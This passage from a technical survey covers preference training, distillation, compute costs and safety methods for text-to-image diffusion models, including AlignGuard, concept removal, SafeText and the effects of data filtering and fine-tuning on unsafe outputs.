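| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 8 | 28.81 | 32.74 | 22.49 | 22.91 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The gains don't shrink steadily with size. All three students finished at about the same HPSv2.1 score, so SDXL gained the most mainly because it started lowest. All three were slightly worse than their teachers at placing objects in the right position, a skill that neither reward targets.

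DMDR also needed extra techniques early in training. It gives the teacher temporary LoRA weights that shift its predictions towards the student's still poor images, and it compares the teacher and student mainly at high noise levels, where only the layout is visible.

Another group had less success with DMDR. Fan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *R_dm*, trained their own version on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with reinforcement learning, and its HPSv2.1 score was only 0.5 above the teacher's, compared with a gain of 3.0 in the original reinforcement learning experiments. The two groups used different test prompts and perhaps different settings, so the method may be sensitive to details that a new user would have to rediscover.

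Fan and colleagues' method gained 1.4 points on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and 3.5 points on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at 512 × 512. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium started lower, at 27.8 compared with 29.0, so it had more room to improve.

#### How the cost grows

A larger model needs the same number of passes per image, but going from PixArt-α at 512 × 512 pixels to FLUX.1-dev at 1,024 × 1,024 would multiply the compute for each pass by about 80. FLUX.1-dev has 20 times as many weights, and each image has four times as many pixels.

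Actual totals have grown less, partly because newer methods train on fewer images. Fan and colleagues used about 1 million images for their larger run, compared with Luo's estimated 16 million for one stage. The run would take about 200 H200 GPU-hours, excluding decoding and reward scoring, based on roughly 13 passes per image and the earlier timings for a similar model. A variant that updates the student twice for each batch needed half as many images and scored 30.0 instead of 30.4.

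Few-step students also reduce the compute needed for reinforcement learning on larger images. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, generating a batch of 16 images on an H100 took 0.4 to 1.2 seconds with DMDR and 9 to 11 seconds with the multi-step model.

GPU-hours do not grow with model size at a fixed rate. In the distillation results described earlier, 1.x-Distill took 1.5 times as many GPU-hours on a model with four times as many weights, while eDMD took three times as many NPU-hours on a model with just over twice as many weights.

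A well-aligned small model may also compete with a larger one without matching it in every respect. Luo and colleagues report that their one-step SDXL model beat FLUX.1-dev on average HPSv2.1 score but scored lower on prompts for photographs, 28.6 compared with 29.1. The model sometimes drew faces and hands incorrectly, which they attribute to generating the image in a single step.

### Preference training on stronger models

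Diffusion-DPO has a longer series of results because Lu and colleagues tested it on four models with the same 3,200 prompts. The scores are medians.

| Model | Weights, billions | Training images | HPSv2.1, original | HPSv2.1, trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | 0.86 | Pick-a-Pic v2 | 23.61 | 25.11 | 1.50 |
| SDXL | 2.6 | Pick-a-Pic v2 | 28.45 | 30.06 | 1.61 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 2 | Its own | 30.75 | 31.13 | 0.38 |
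| FLUX.1-dev | 12 | Its own | 30.50 | 30.84 | 0.34 |

The gains are much smaller for the two newer models, but size can't be the main reason, since Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is smaller than SDXL. The newer models started with higher scores and were trained on different data. Two images from the same model for the same prompt may differ less than two images from the varied models in Pick-a-Pic, which would give the newer models less to learn from.

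A better method, PNAPO, recovered some of the gain. It stores the noise behind each image, and it raised HPSv2.1 by 0.87 on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and by 1.21 on FLUX.1-dev. On a second set of 7,459 prompts, Lu and colleagues measured gains of 1.13 and 1.36. FLUX.1-dev, the larger model, gained more on both sets and needed only 1.7 times as many GPU-hours. In a test, ten people chose the trained FLUX.1-dev 56 per cent of the time overall and 72 per cent for visual appeal, but only 52 per cent for matching the text.

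None of these comparisons varies model size alone. A controlled test would train several sizes of the same architecture on the same data, apply one alignment method to each with equal tuning, and have people judge the results. Companies have used several academic methods on models with 6 to 80 billion weights, which shows that the methods can run at that scale. But their reports don't compare the finished model with an otherwise identical one trained without the method, so outsiders can't tell how much each method contributed.

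### What one model's alignment can do for another

Reward models transfer most easily because they score finished pictures, regardless of how a model made them. DMDR used the same two reward models for all three of its teachers. Ordinary preference pairs also transfer if the pictures are good enough for the new model. PNAPO's pairs with stored noise don't transfer, but Lu and colleagues could reuse the prompts and the reward model.

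LoRA weights are much harder to transfer, because the added matrices have to match the dimensions of the model's weight matrices. A LoRA trained on SDXL fits a fine-tuned or distilled copy of SDXL with the same architecture, but not FLUX.1-dev. Even on such a copy, whether it still has the intended effect depends on how much the weights have changed.

Distillation is another way to pass on alignment. Luo and colleagues' student model improved when its teacher was a DPO-aligned SDXL. Distillation can also pass on side effects. The DPO-aligned SDXL had a worse FID than the original on photographic captions (21.5 compared with 15.9), and the student's FID rose slightly, from 21.2 to 22.1, with the aligned teacher.

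### Low-cost ways to make a model safer

*Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* points out that safety differs from attractiveness because some content must never appear. An unattractive picture only lowers the average quality. If training cut the rate of prohibited pictures from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, a service making a million pictures a day would still produce 1,000 prohibited ones daily. A safety method therefore has to work on unusual prompts as well as typical ones.

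*AlignGuard* (2024) adapts preference training to safety without human labels. A language model lists unsafe concepts and writes prompts about them, along with safe counterparts. The image model generates a picture from each prompt, and training uses a DPO loss to make the safe picture more likely even when the prompt is unsafe. AlignGuard trains a separate LoRA for each category of harm, then merges them based on which LoRA is most active for each weight.

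By the earlier count, training on such a pair with LoRA takes about six forward passes, while generating its two pictures in 50 guided steps takes 200. Most of the compute therefore goes into making the data, unless training reuses each pair many times. PNAPO's 20.8 and 35.2 GPU-hours roughly indicate how much compute a preference run needs on a modern model, but a safety run may need more or fewer pairs.

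Concept removal changes the model's weights so that it no longer draws a particular thing. In a version that Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model learns to replace its prediction for the concept with

prediction without prompt − η × (prediction with concept − prediction without prompt).

Here η is a positive number, and a frozen copy of the original model makes both predictions. The formula reverses classifier-free guidance, so it steers the picture away from the concept. Each training example takes two passes through the frozen model and one training pass, which together use about as much compute as five forward passes, plus the passes that produce the noisy image. The method needs no image dataset, but the developer has to name every concept in advance.

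*SafeText* (2025) describes a third approach, which trains the text encoder and leaves the image model unchanged. Training changes how the encoder represents unsafe prompts while keeping its representation of safe ones nearly the same. This should take little compute, because training needs only prompts and the text encoder runs once per image instead of once per denoising step.

#### Do the effects extend to other wordings?

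A model can pass a safety test on familiar prompts and still produce unsafe images when the same request is reworded. The SafeText experiments therefore used both hand-written unsafe prompts and prompts that a search program had adapted to each model, including the aligned one, which makes the test much harder than a fixed list. They also used three sets of safe prompts to check that the model still drew ordinary pictures properly.

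Whether a prompt produces an unsafe picture depends on chance as well as wording. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, used a model trained on filtered data to generate 16 pictures for each of 256 test prompts. They found that 57 per cent of the prompts never produced an unsafe picture, 40 per cent sometimes did, and 2 per cent always did. A test with one picture per prompt would therefore miss many prompts that can produce unsafe pictures.

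### Filtering the training data

To find out how much unsafe training images contribute to unsafe outputs, Friedrich and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-weight models with the same architecture and training settings on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. They used LlavaGuard, a vision-language model, to label the training images and assess the outputs, and checked the results with three other classifiers.

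The original experiments took about 3,400 H100 GPU-hours. Of these, 2,581 went to 21 pre-training runs, about 370 to labelling 7.94 million training images, and 235 to seven fine-tuning runs. The rest went to generating and evaluating about a million images. Later control experiments took about 2,900 hours on a newer processor, the GB200.

The table shows the percentage of outputs that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe across 10,000 test prompts. The last column gives this percentage after fine-tuning on a small set of attractive, safe pictures.

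| Training images, millions | Share unsafe | Unsafe outputs | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 | 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 7.9 | 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 8.2 | 5.0% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 8.6 | 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| 1.0 | 1.2% | 21.5% | 29.3% |
| 1.0 | 9.6% | 26.2% | 30.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 33.1% |

These rates are high because 9,000 of the 10,000 prompts were unsafe. On the 1,000 safe prompts, about 1 per cent of each model's pictures were unsafe, regardless of training data.

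The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The datasets in the second and sixth rows contain the same 96,000 unsafe images, but mixing them with fewer safe ones raised the rate from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent. Removing a given share of the unsafe images was about as effective with 1 million images as with 8 million.

Because results varied between training runs, Friedrich and colleagues trained five copies each of the 0 and 1.2 per cent models. The filtered copies averaged between 14.5 and 19.3 per cent and the unfiltered ones between 21.6 and 22.0, so filtering had a real effect, though its size is uncertain. Filtering had no measurable effect on image quality, but these were weak models, with ImageReward scores around −1.2, and it might reduce the quality of a stronger model.

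#### Why filtering isn't enough

A model trained on no images labelled unsafe still produced unsafe pictures for about one in six test prompts. Unsafe training images mislabelled as safe explain only a little of this. When Friedrich and colleagues kept only images that all four classifiers labelled safe, the rate fell to 13.6 per cent. Replacing the AI-generated training images with filtered web photographs raised it to 23.1 per cent.

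Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the model can produce unsafe images by combining things it learned from safe ones. This is also a problem for concept removal, because a model may be able to rebuild an erased concept from parts that remain.

Changing the text encoder made a larger difference. With filtered data, the rate was 14.7 per cent using an ordinary CLIP encoder and 9.6 per cent using SafeCLIP, a version trained to suppress unsafe meanings. But the image model learns to work with its encoder during pre-training, so a developer can't easily replace the encoder afterwards.

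Model size had almost no effect on the rate of unsafe pictures in the range tested. A model with 3.6 billion weights produced 16.3 per cent unsafe pictures with filtered data and 19.7 per cent with unfiltered data, close to the smaller model's figures. But among 17 open models released between 2022 and early 2026, the rate rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Newer models differ in many ways besides size, and more realistic pictures may be easier for a classifier to recognise as unsafe.

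### What later fine-tuning does

Ordinary alignment can make a model less safe. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 3,100 pictures chosen for their looks, much as Meta did for Emu. All four classifiers rated every picture safe, yet fine-tuning raised every model's unsafe rate. The filtered model's rate rose by 8.7 points, to above the unfiltered model's rate before fine-tuning. Filtering still helped, but the gap between the models with 0 and 9.6 per cent unsafe data narrowed from 9.8 points to 6.9.

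The damage took very little compute. The original fine-tuning ran for 20,000 steps, which took about 34 H100 GPU-hours per model. In a later test, the same 8.7-point rise appeared after 1,000 steps, which would take less than two GPU-hours at that speed. The SafeCLIP model's rate rose by a similar amount, from 9.2 to 18.6 per cent, although it remained safer than the standard model. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes the model more capable and realistic in general, including when a prompt asks for something unsafe. They did not test preference training or reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether those have the same effect.

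Safety training applied after pre-training can wear off too. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on harmless pictures can bring back concepts that earlier training had suppressed. Its remedy is to keep the safety training in a separate LoRA. The developer fine-tunes the model without it, then adds both sets of changes to the original weights when generating pictures:

weights = original + changes for the new task + changes for safety.

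Later training can't overwrite the safety LoRA because the LoRA isn't part of the model during that training. The LoRA and the later changes could still interfere with each other, and the protection works only if whoever runs the model includes the LoRA. The paper calls this approach an intermediate solution.

### Filter first or correct afterwards?

LlavaGuard labelled about 21,500 images per GPU-hour. At that speed, labelling the 208.62 million images used for Boogu-Image-0.1 would take about 9,700 GPU-hours. That is around 5 per cent of the roughly 200,000 GPU-hours that the model's stated training cost would buy. A smaller classifier could do it in fewer.

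Correcting a finished model takes far less compute than pre-training it again on filtered data. PNAPO took about 35 GPU-hours on FLUX.1-dev, and even a safety run that needed ten times as many would use about 350. Pre-training took 290,000 GPU-hours for Z-Image, so anyone who starts from published weights has little choice but to correct the model.

A company training a new model still has good reason to filter its images, even though correcting the model afterwards takes less compute. It labels the images once and every later version benefits, whereas it may have to repeat a correction after each round of fine-tuning. Filtering also doesn't require anyone to name each concept in advance, although it depends on which images the classifier labels unsafe. Filtering the 1.2 per cent dataset removed only about a fifth of the unsafe outputs, so the company would still need to correct the model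 afterwards.

How much safety improves per GPU-hour is still unknown. Measuring this would require applying filtering, preference training and concept removal to the same model, testing them on the same reworded prompts, and repeating the test after ordinary fine-tuning.
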